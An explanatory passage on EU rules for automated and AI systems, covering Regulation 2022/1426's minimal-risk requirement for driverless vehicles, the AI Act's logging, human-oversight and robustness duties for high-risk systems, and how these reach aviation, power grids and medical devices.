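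EU Regulation 2022/1426 is binding and requires fully automated vehicles to recognise when they are leaving their operational design domain and to bring themselves to a state of minimal risk, usually a standstill. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) provides the European Commission's guidance on testing and on the design domain. The regulation doesn't apply in California, but such a requirement is meant to prevent cases like a car driving into a closed construction zone.

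Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have automatic logs, human oversight with a way to stop the system, and robustness, which may be achieved through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. These requirements apply to aircraft and cars only indirectly, because the Act amends the laws for each sector so that the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA wrote its proposed specifications in response. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to carry the specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

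The 2024 text of the EU AI Act applies more directly to some other systems that use learned predictors. A learned safety component counts as high-risk if it is in an electricity network, or in an insulin pump that needs outside approval as a medical device. MLex's *EU AI Act delays and changes* reports that the Commission has since proposed amendments that would delay key duties for high-risk systems.
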